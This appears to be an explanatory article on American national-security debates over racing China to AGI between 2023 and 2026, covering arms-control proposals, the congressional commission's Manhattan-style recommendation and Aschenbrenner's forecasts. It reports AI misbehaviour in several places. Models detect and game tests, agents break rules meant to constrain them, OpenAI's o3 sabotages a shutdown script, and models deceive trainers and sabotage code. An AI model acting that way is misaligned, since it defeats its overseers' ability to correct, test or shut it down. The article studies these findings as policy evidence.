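# United States National Security Positions on Racing to AGI, 2023–2026

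## Who speaks for national security, and what racing to AGI means

Since 2023, people who work on American national security have disagreed about whether the United States should race China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. In October 2023 Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, proposed arms control for AI. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress instead called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Donald Trump said the two had agreed to do some "joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

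Most of what people said and wrote about racing to AGI between 2023 and 2026 was nonbinding advice. It is easy to mistake for policy because a commission's report, a think tank paper and a retired official's essay can all reach the public as the view of "national security experts".

### The terms

There is no agreed threshold for AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) sets a very high one, requiring systems to at least equal people "across all cognitive domains" and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) falls in between, defining AGI as a system that matches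 the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. A system could meet the CNAS definition well before the Commission's, so two officials who both call AGI close may mean different systems.

Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest the gap could be as wide as the one between people and frogs. Many writers expect it to follow AGI quickly through what is usually called an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems help with AI research, the research yields better systems, and those systems do the next round of research faster. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas take time to pass through procurement, production and everyday practice. Since September 2026 the White House has used "super intelligence" for AI in general, which can mislead readers of official statements.

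A government is racing when reaching AGI before a rival matters more to it than its other goals, including having time to test whether the system is safe, and it accepts added risk to get there first. It can fund laboratories and keep advanced chips from China without racing in this sense. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is about AI in general and leaves open whether the United States should race to AGI. The Commission explicitly asked for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

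A decisive advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on other great powers, even nuclear-armed ones. This requires much more than having the best model. Analysts who take the idea seriously imagine AI that finds and destroys a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or that runs an impenetrable missile defense, so that the rival's nuclear weapons no longer deter. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such schemes even against superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead before it matters. Much political talk doesn't explain how a lead in AI would become a decisive advantage. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slightly better frontier model is supposed to lead to military domination, and which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long.

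Loss of control is the possibility that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop or reverse. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", which excludes ordinary malfunctions that engineers can fix. The system must be able to undermine human control and must tend to use that ability. It need not be malicious, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, which would prevent it from reaching the goal. Permanent loss of control could mean extinction, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also includes futures in which people survive at the margins. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI showed early signs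 of the relevant abilities, at levels too low to make loss of control possible.

In December 2026 the strongest models work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, they write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Rendall and colleagues think coding agents' current role in building AI is arguably the early stage of an intelligence explosion. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few hold that it has arrived, so officials can no longer count on leaving it to their successors. Reliability has lagged behind. Frontier systems can often detect when someone is testing them and sometimes adjust their behavior, and investigators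 have caught AI agents knowingly breaking rules meant to constrain them.

### How states that want safety end up racing

Much of this argument rests on the "security dilemma," a term John Herz coined in 1950 for a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind and everyone ends up worse off (Quincy Institute, *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?*, 2022). Suppose Washington builds an enormous data center so that China can never coerce it. Beijing cannot see what the data center is for, assumes the worst and builds its own. Washington then takes the Chinese project as proof that it was right to start. This can happen even if both governments want only safety. A rival's AI is harder to assess than its missiles were, because satellite photographs don't show what a model can do.

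The security dilemma varies in severity. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses a simple game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, to work out when rivals can cooperate despite it. Cooperation is more likely when a state loses little by being cheated and gains little by cheating, when both sides profit from cooperating, and when each expects the other to cooperate. A decisive advantage would remove the first of those conditions, because a state that was cheated would lose everything to the cheater. Belief in such an advantage can therefore drive a race even if the belief is false.

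Security hawks hold that America must reach AGI first because a Chinese lead would be intolerable. They reply that the spiral explains conflict between states that want only security, and they do not think China is such a state. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote in 2024 of China's "goal of displacing the United States as the leading global power". If that is right, Beijing would exploit American restraint rather than show restraint itself. Much of the disagreement about racing stems from this older disagreement about China.

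A race could also end in a pre-emptive or preventive attack. In RAND's *Striking First* (2006), Karl Mueller and colleagues define a pre-emptive attack as one by a state that believes its enemy is about to strike. Their model case is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. In a preventive attack, the threat is more distant, but the attacker would rather fight now than later, usually because it expects the balance of power to shift against it. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were both preventive. Under the law, a truly pre-emptive attack can count as self-defense, but a preventive one usually cannot. Officials still blur the distinction, and the Bush administration's 2002 strategy used "preemption" for both.

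Bombing or hacking a rival's data centers to keep it from reaching AGI would be preventive, since no attack is imminent. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless computing. They think that might change if one side could see that the other's AI was already in an intelligence explosion.

### Whose words commit the government

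Only the executive branch carries out policy. The president and the departments under him can order agencies to act, restrict chip exports and negotiate with Beijing, but a president's remark is weaker than a signed order. Trump announced an intention when he spoke of "joint guardrails", and jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

Congress commits the country through laws and budgets, which need majorities in both chambers, so individual members cannot do so alone. *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks voiced concern about China eroding America's lead in AI. As a committee chairman, Mast can help advance a bill, but the two men's public statements have no legal force.

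Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for national security. It is an advisory body, and Congress can ignore its recommendations. According to the Commission's fact sheet, each party's leader in each chamber chooses three of its 12 members, who serve two-year terms. All 12 approved the 2024 report, which listed the AGI program first among 32 recommendations, but they voted on the report as a whole, so the vote does not show how strongly each member supported that item. One member, Jacob Helberg, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the military. That tie is relevant because the recommendation included multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, though it does not explain the other 11 votes.

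RAND is a nonprofit research organization that began in 1946 as a project for the Army's air forces. It runs four federally funded research centers, whose sponsors include the Army and the office of the secretary of war (the defense secretary's current title). RAND says that it does not advocate specific policies and that it chooses topics largely in response to requests from clients and grantmakers. Its papers therefore present their authors' findings and can contradict each other. RAND's work on AGI, including a 2025 list of five problems for national security, is done in a separate Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, whose papers do not state the Pentagon's opinion. Operating income and philanthropic gifts fund that center, and RAND says donors have no influence on the results.

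CNAS takes money from individuals, corporations, foundations and governments. Responsible Statecraft (2021), a magazine critical of American military spending, counted 29 defense companies among its donors, with Northrop Grumman the largest, and also listed Amazon and Google. It quoted a CNAS co-founder, Michèle Flournoy, as saying, "Every funder has intent." Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security Work on AI Governance* records a grant of $4.8 million over three years from a program concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Arms makers and cloud companies may profit from an AI race, while Open Philanthropy worries about where one would lead, so the donor list alone does not predict what a CNAS author will conclude.

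The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is largely Eric Schmidt's institution. Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, founded SCSP in October 2021 and heads it. SCSP describes itself as a subsidiary of another Schmidt foundation (Special Competitive Studies Project, 2021). Its board includes former defense officials such as former deputy secretary of defense Robert Work. Schmidt had also led a commission on AI and national security that Congress created. When his views on racing changed, readers had reason to check whether SCSP's publications changed too.

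Former officials speak only for themselves. They know how the government makes decisions, and current officials return their calls, but they have no authority. Henry Kissinger, for example, had been out of government for 46 years when he proposed talks with China on AI.

### Four positions and three questions

Arguments since 2023 fall into four main positions. Security hawks want to race and win. A second group would compete hard but deter any country, including the United States, from trying to seize dominance. Its best-known proposal, published by Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in March 2025, relies on the threat of sabotage. Kissinger and Allison represent a third position, which favors negotiated limits between rivals that continue to compete. A fourth group says nobody should build superintelligence yet because nobody knows how to control it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*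 (2025) is close to this last position. It lists numerous ways an American crash program could fail, many of them catastrophic, and suggests that such a program might have to switch to building the technology needed to enforce a halt.

The positions differ mainly in how they answer three questions.

| Position | Would AGI give a decisive advantage? | Would its builder control it? | Would China hold back if America did? |
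|---|---|---|---|
| Race and win | Likely enough that coming second is intolerable | Yes, or the risk is worth taking | No |
| Compete, but deter bids for dominance | Possibly, so rivals would sabotage the attempt | Not reliably | Only if a bid looked sure to fail |
| Negotiate limits | Uncertain, and dangerous to test | Doubtful enough to give both sides a reason to talk | Perhaps, if each could check on the other |
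| Do not build superintelligence yet | Not for a builder who cannot control it | No, not with present methods | It would have to, by agreement or enforcement |

People combine these positions. In August 2026, CNAS recommended diplomatic channels with China on AI and, in the same list, advised Washington to prepare to steal AGI technology if China got it first.

The case for racing is strongest if AGI would be decisive, its builder could control it, and China would pursue it whatever America does. Coming second would be harmful but survivable if AGI is not decisive, and winning would be worth little if the builder cannot control it. A hawk can answer that these conditions need not be certain, and that even a modest chance of Chinese dominance justifies large risks. But Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a system powerful enough to overwhelm a nuclear-armed state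 would also do the most damage if it escaped, so control matters more the more decisive AGI looks.

The question about China is the hardest to answer from outside. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and CNAS finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley. Both findings describe China's behavior while it is behind, so they can't establish what it would do if the United States stopped and China had a chance to take the lead.

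## 2023: Kissinger and Allison propose arms control for AI

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) asked Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to talk privately about the catastrophic risks of AI, and to start working on limits while only their two countries could train the most advanced models. *Foreign Affairs* published the essay on October 13, 2023, a month before the two presidents were due to meet in California. Wang Jisi, a Chinese scholar who visited Kissinger two days before it came out, recalled in a tribute on Peking University's website that Kissinger described the essay as advice for that summit.

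Security professionals had reason to listen to Kissinger and Allison. Kissinger had negotiated the 1972 SALT agreement, which capped American and Soviet missile launchers, and had helped end China's diplomatic isolation in the same decade. China's leaders still received him as a friend. In July 2023, at the age of 100, he discussed AI in Beijing with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, according to Caixin Global's *Kissinger Back in Beijing* (2023), and Xi met him in the villa where Kissinger had first met Premier Zhou Enlai 52 years before. Allison had been an assistant secretary of defense and had written a standard study of the Cuban missile crisis.

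Neither man was a technologist. Eric Schmidt guided Kissinger on AI and wrote two books on the subject with him, the second also with Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft. Schmidt later moved toward deterrence.

Kissinger had been working toward the proposal for some time. At Washington National Cathedral in November 2022, he said that unless the leading powers found ways to limit AI, "it is simply a mad race for some catastrophe." Ignatius reports in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger* that Kissinger wanted Biden to tell Xi that neither side could gain a lasting edge, and that their first principle should be never to fight a high-tech war against each other. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2023), Kissinger warned that machines might soon be able to refuse to be shut off. The October essay was more modest. It contains no pledge about war, and its first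 request is for each president to explain what his own country is doing.

### What the nuclear age could teach

Kissinger and Allison began with the United States' 1946 offer to hand its atomic weapons to a United Nations authority if every other country agreed not to build any. The Soviet Union rejected the offer. They saw the same flaw in Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause in AI development, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's demand for a global governing body. Each would require the leading states to give up some of their sovereignty. They wrote that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival.

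During the Cold War, the superpowers succeeded in cooperating on narrower goals they shared, even as each tried to get ahead. They curbed the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, stopped testing them in the atmosphere, and limited missile defenses so that neither side would feel pressed to strike first. *The National Insecurity of AI* (Allison, 2024) adds the example of permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Once the United States had them, it was safer if the Soviet Union had them too. Such cooperation requires very little trust because each side benefits when the other is careful.

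Kissinger and Allison saw several differences between AI and nuclear weapons. They argued that private companies, rather than governments, are building AI, and that companies in fierce competition will give too little weight to the national interest. Inspectors can count warheads, but AI advances in laboratories and in people's heads, and outsiders can hardly see where a country has deployed it. It also moves too fast for negotiations that last decades. They wanted restraints in place before states built AI into their defenses and before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts in 2023 expected within five years.

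The biggest weakness in Kissinger and Allison's case is verification. By their own account, Cold War limits emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing, but they offered no way to do that for AI.

### What they asked for

Kissinger and Allison proposed that the United States begin with domestic measures. Every company able to train leading models would set up a group to study the geopolitical consequences of its work. The president and Congress would appoint a nonpartisan commission to propose mandatory safeguards, including continuous assessment of the computing power used for training and stress tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model.

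Kissinger and Allison proposed that Biden and Xi meet without waiting for any of this. Each would explain how he personally judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic applications, and how it kept its companies from exporting danger. They would then appoint an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists, modeled on "Track II" diplomacy, in which respected people talk without formally representing their governments. Formal negotiations would come later, first among the countries with advanced AI programs. They were eventually meant to produce an international framework and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material isn't diverted to weapons.

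Kissinger and Allison never mention AGI by name, and they propose no limit on what models can do. They call for guidelines against "the most dangerous advances and applications of AI". The word "advances" could include AGI, but they don't say which advances they mean or who would decide. Their concrete measures concern testing, disclosure and misuse. They argue against a pause by saying that no great power has ever given up a technology that might decide a great-power contest. That argument would also count against a ban on AGI.

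A government could therefore accept the whole proposal and still try to win the race. Allison wrote in 2024 that the American security community was "virtually unanimous" that the country must remain the leader in AI, and he called nationalizing the AI companies "sheer fantasy".

### Why AI is hard to limit

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre, examined what makes arms control last, a practical question that the Foreign Affairs essay left open. Scharre is director of studies at CNAS, and Lamberth used to work there. They studied a century and a half of attempts to restrict weapons and concluded that a limit lasts when states want it and are able to keep it.

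When states decide whether to limit a weapon, they weigh how useful it is against how horrible or destabilizing it seems. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet governments have banned chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because they find them more useful. Arms control mostly succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable. Lamberth and Scharre wrote about military AI in general, but their finding implies that the more firmly a government believes AGI would bring a decisive advantage, the less likely it is to accept a limit on it.

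Maintaining an arms control limit requires a clear rule, armed forces that can obey it, a way to check the other side's compliance, and preferably few parties. AI meets only the last condition, as long as the United States and China are the only two parties that matter. A clear rule is difficult to write because AI is a general-purpose technology. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on military AI to nineteenth-century powers agreeing on "no industrialization". Narrow rules are easier to write, but states can break them by mistake. Germany and Britain both refrained from bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War, until German bombers strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Within weeks both sides had abandoned restraint.

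Verifying compliance is the hardest part of AI arms control. A missile guided by advanced software can look the same as one without it. Inspectors could examine the code, but the owner could change it after they left, and an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance might also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit. States could instead regulate what outsiders can see. They might ban all small armed drones, regardless of their software, or agree on how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels. Such rules might prevent accidents at sea, but they wouldn't cover a model running in a data center.

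Lamberth and Scharre think compute is the most promising point of control. In 2023 training a leading model took thousands of specialized chips running for weeks, and only a few countries made the equipment needed to produce those chips. A violator would need so many chips that even imperfect controls could work. Controlling compute is less effective once a model is trained, because running the model takes much less compute and it can be leaked online, as Meta's LLaMA was in 2023. Better algorithms also weaken the controls by reducing the compute needed for training. The compute needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021.

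To preserve this point of control, Lamberth and Scharre want Washington to hold back China's chip industry and keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology. This also creates a diplomatic problem, because Beijing is unlikely to see such measures as groundwork for a fair agreement.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control in their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). They argue that because military and civilian AI are often identical and AI is used throughout the economy, effective verification would expose a country's military and commercial secrets to its rival. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognizable, for instance through watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts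 and avoid exclusion from rich markets. The cartel could make rules on military uses workable, but a private laboratory could follow them all while training AGI for civilian customers.

### The sceptics and the replies

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject arms control for AI altogether. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank long doubtful of arms control, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They think Beijing favors international rules on AI partly because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will make American companies comply while the Communist Party shields Chinese ones. The other reason they give is that China is behind, so anything that slows everyone down helps it catch up.

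They object to arms control on the grounds of verification, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign, which leaves an inspector nothing to count. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the paper containing this argument, working from ideas that came out of a conversation with one of them. They want Washington to deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and talent, without asking for China's consent, and to go "as quickly as possible".

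The verification point is sound but limited, and Lamberth and Scharre had already emphasized it. The history supports Dodge and Hochberg's case less than they suppose. They cite Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles, but they also note that the other parties knew about those breaches and lacked the will to respond, so better inspection would have changed nothing. Their evidence that China would cheat comes mainly from its record on trade agreements, which is a fair reason for caution but doesn't show what Beijing would do about a danger to itself.

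Their remedy is also in tension with their claim that nobody can inspect or cap the inputs to AI, because it depends on tracking those inputs well enough to keep them from China. They concede that the existing controls leak, and point to three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in February 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Denial doesn't need China's cooperation, as a treaty would, but both require knowing where the chips are.

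Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behavior, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. The tests were contrived, but Dodge and Hochberg take them seriously as a reason to control the spread of advanced AI. The results also support Kissinger's case for arms control, because keeping chips from China would not stop an American model from resisting shutdown.

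Allison had already answered the charge that talking to China is "a fool's errand". He wrote that the Soviet Union was at least as deadly an adversary, yet it and the United States still found common interests. This supports talks more than treaties, because it shows that enemies can agree but not that they could verify an agreement about software. It is also a stronger reply to people who oppose any talks than to Dodge and Hochberg, who mainly object to binding rules.

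Shaw, Herzog and Potter's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) accepts that AI fits poorly with treaties that define, limit and monitor a capability. It calls instead for restraint to begin earlier, while developers are still deciding what to build and release. In April 2026 the three researchers' institution, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, brought more than 100 people from AI companies, governments and weapons laboratories to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. The organizers then issued seven principles, including that people must keep meaningful control over the use of nuclear weapons. Herzog is also an associate at Harvard's Belfer Center, which Allison used to direct.

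This avoids the verification problem by making compliance voluntary. Shaw and colleagues concentrate on threats from nuclear and biological weapons that fall between human extinction and a terrorist's homemade bomb, so a race to AGI is largely outside their subject. They also describe a bleak setting for arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. That spring, negotiators at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty cut every mention of AI from their draft and still failed to agree. Kissinger and Allison had cited both treaties as examples of what rivals could achieve.

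### From Woodside to Lima

The United States and China took up the easiest part of the proposal at once. When Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, they agreed that government experts from both countries should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Wang thought Kissinger and Allison deserved some of the credit. The timing is consistent with that, but the White House's accounts of the talks don't mention the essay. Kissinger had offered to coordinate the American side of an unofficial dialogue, but he died two weeks after the summit.

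The experts met once, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), officials from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce represented the United States and raised China's misuse of AI. China's foreign ministry led its delegation, which also included the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. In the Chinese account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, China protested against American "restrictions and pressure" on its AI sector and said the United Nations should lead on governance. The meeting ended without an agreement, which MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, partly blame on the makeup of the delegations. They want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts.

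The Geneva talks matched the proposal more in form than in substance. The two governments described how they handled AI risk, much as Kissinger and Allison had wanted the presidents to do. But officials spoke in place of the presidents, and the independent scientists who were supposed to inform the next round were absent. The quarrel over chips also confirmed how awkward it is to seek a rival's cooperation while restricting its supply of computing power.

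The only substantive result came in Lima on November 16, 2024, when Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's summary made the same point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before. When a reporter reminded him that China had recently refused to sign a similar declaration in Seoul, Sullivan would not explain the change, and said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and now there was.

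The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions was close to what Kissinger and Allison had in mind. Like the electronic locks on warheads, it served each side's interest in the other's caution. It also required little new of the United States, which had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 nuclear policy, and Sullivan saw no imminent risk of anyone handing launch decisions to a machine. But neither side could verify the other's compliance. Lamberth and Scharre had used AI in nuclear command and control as their example of a restriction that an adversary probably could not observe. Rivals can accept an unverifiable promise when neither wants to do what it forbids, but few security hawks would say that neither side wants to build AGI.

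In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan called the Lima statement a first step in reducing nuclear risk, which he distinguished from arms control, and said further steps would depend on China. The statement set no limit on training, compute or the pursuit of AGI. When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump, who had just won the presidential election, would carry the agreement out, Sullivan said, "No, obviously not." Within days of the Lima meeting, a commission advising Congress called for a race to AGI. The United States and China did not open new talks on AI until 2026.

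## 2024: The security case that America must reach AGI first

The most detailed argument for reaching AGI before China came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI researcher rather than a security official. He published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, a few weeks after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva. He predicted AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade, and argued that democracy might not survive if China got there first.

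Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. By his own account, retold in Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), OpenAI dismissed him that spring after he sent its board a memo about security. Axios (2024) noted that he had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stands to profit if investors come to share his forecasts. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a proposal for securing such a project, credits his essay with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence from Silicon Valley into the mainstream, five months before the congressional commission recommended one for AGI.

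The case for racing has five premises:

1. **AGI is near.** Aschenbrenner found it "strikingly plausible" that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, expected AI smarter than Nobel laureates in most scientific fields by the same year.
2. **The first country to hold it gains a decisive or lasting advantage.** Aschenbrenner thinks the leader could disarm a nuclear power. Amodei and Pottinger make a weaker claim, that advances in AI build on one another and an early leader would stay stronger for decades.
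3. **China will pursue AGI whatever America does.** Aschenbrenner expects an all-out effort once the Communist Party sees what AI can do, and wants Washington to plan for one.
4. **An authoritarian lead is worse than the risks of haste.** Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with obedient machines, which would end the threat of coups and revolts and could make his rule permanent.
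5. **A lead buys time for safety.** Aschenbrenner argues that a country far enough ahead can slow down at the most dangerous moment, while one that is neck and neck with a rival cannot.

Someone who accepts the first four premises could still think a race is too dangerous. The claim that a lead would allow time for safety is meant to answer that worry by presenting the lead as the way to avoid recklessness.

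### From trend lines to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, each a tenfold increase. In his first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grows about threefold a year, or half an order of magnitude. He thinks better algorithms contribute about the same gain. Together, the two trends increase "effective compute" roughly tenfold a year.

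His best guess was a 100,000-fold increase between GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and the end of 2027. A similar increase separated GPT-2, which he compares to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compares to a smart high-school student. He reasons that another jump of that size could produce a model as capable as an expert. He also counts "unhobbling", his term for changes, such as letting a model use tools or reason step by step, that turn a chatbot into something closer to a remote colleague.

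Aschenbrenner defines AGI as a system that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. This is a much lower bar than the congressional commission's, since such a system might be unable to run a factory. He chose this definition because he thinks automating AI research is enough to start an intelligence explosion. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he calculates that the chips in use by 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, soon at ten or more times human speed. He thinks these automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year.

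Aschenbrenner conceded that the trends could break. Laboratories were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw a real chance that progress would stall. He considered the shortage of computing power for experiments the most important obstacle to an intelligence explosion, because a million times more researchers could not run a million times more experiments. He therefore assumed that research would go only ten times faster, and he expected even that much because automated researchers would choose better experiments and make fewer mistakes. The tenfold figure was a judgment, supported partly by conversations with colleagues, and much of his timetable after 2027 depended on it.

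### What a lead of one or two years is worth

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China, Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. If superintelligence produced a century of military invention in less than a decade, he argues, a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. He thinks even a few months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion.

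He also writes that with a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were safe, or move much of its computing power to safety research, "cashing in" part of the lead. With a two-month lead, he expects that it would race ahead without pausing. Once American victory was certain, Washington would offer China a deal in which China accepted safety rules and gave up its own superintelligence, and America shared the peaceful benefits and promised not to interfere in China's affairs.

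This reverses the order that Kissinger and Allison had proposed, in which the rivals would start discussing limits while still competing. Aschenbrenner thinks an early treaty would collapse. In the 1980s the superpowers could cut their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by cheating. A country that cheated on an AI treaty would gain far more, if a lead is worth as much as he believes.

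*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of the essay, argues that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous race he predicts more likely. Aschenbrenner answers that Beijing will react to the technology itself, such as trillion-dollar data centers and software that replaces engineers, whatever Americans write about it. He admitted that the Chinese Communist Party probably had not yet grasped the importance of AGI. His claim about China was therefore a forecast, and in 2026 outside analysts still saw no clear Chinese race to superintelligence.

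### A government project behind locked doors

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will take charge of AGI development. He expects officials to become alarmed in 2026 or 2027, after AI does something frightening, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. By 2027 or 2028, the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might remain private and work with the Pentagon as Boeing does. He expects the intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029.

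He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also defends it. He argues that no start-up can withstand a determined foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should command what amounts to the country's most powerful weapon. He wants Congress involved and suggests Senate confirmation for the project's main officials. He is confident that the alternative is worse, though not that the government would do the job well.

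His most urgent demand is for security. *Lock Down the Labs* distinguishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, from the algorithmic secrets needed to build it. Weights would matter most once AGI existed, but the secrets mattered already because he thought they could soon be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. He predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

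Aschenbrenner wants data centers cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases, with researchers who are vetted, monitored and confined to secure rooms. Running any code would require approval from several people, and the National Security Agency would keep trying to break in to test the defenses. He answers the complaint that this would slow research by arguing that a country is better off working at 90 percent of its speed and keeping all the benefit than having a rival steal everything. An individual company has less reason to accept the delay, since its American competitors might not.

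### Which of the forecasts have held

Dubach found, from evidence up to May 2026, that most of Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and infrastructure were correct or on track, but most of his political forecasts were not. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, had reached a similar result in March, with Anthropic's model Claude doing most of the analysis. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which is also partly AI-written, says the clearest miss was the predicted decline of open models, which anyone can download and run.

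| Forecast of June 2024 | Due | Record |
|---|---|---|
| AI masters a hard test of PhD-level science | Next generation or two of models | Held. The best score rose from about 60% to 94% by May 2026 |
| Models work on a problem for much longer before answering | By 2027 | Held. OpenAI released the first such model within months |
| Electricity limits American data centers more than chips do | From about 2026 | Held, according to Dubach |
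| One large company earns AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year | Mid-2026 | Behind schedule. Harris found a best figure of $60 billion in March 2026 |
| Open models trail the best by a couple of years | Later in the decade | Wrong so far. The best are months behind |
| American laboratories leak key breakthroughs to China | By mid-2026 | Unresolved, since successful spying stays secret |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job | End of 2027 | On course. AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research |
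| The government runs an AGI project | 2027–28 | Not yet due. No merger and no trillions from Congress |

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts deserve weight because he committed to dates when many people thought AI was stalling, and the automation of research that he predicted for 2027 is already well advanced. This makes the premise that AGI is near much stronger than it was in 2024.

The rest of Aschenbrenner's case has held up less well. He expected governments to treat AI as a weapon once its power became obvious. By mid-2026 AI was far more powerful, yet Washington had loosened its chip controls and approved large chip sales to the Gulf monarchies, where he had warned against building. Dubach also thinks that Aschenbrenner's optimism about controlling AI has held up worst, because later experiments found models deceiving their trainers and sabotaging code.

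### Staying ahead without racing at any cost

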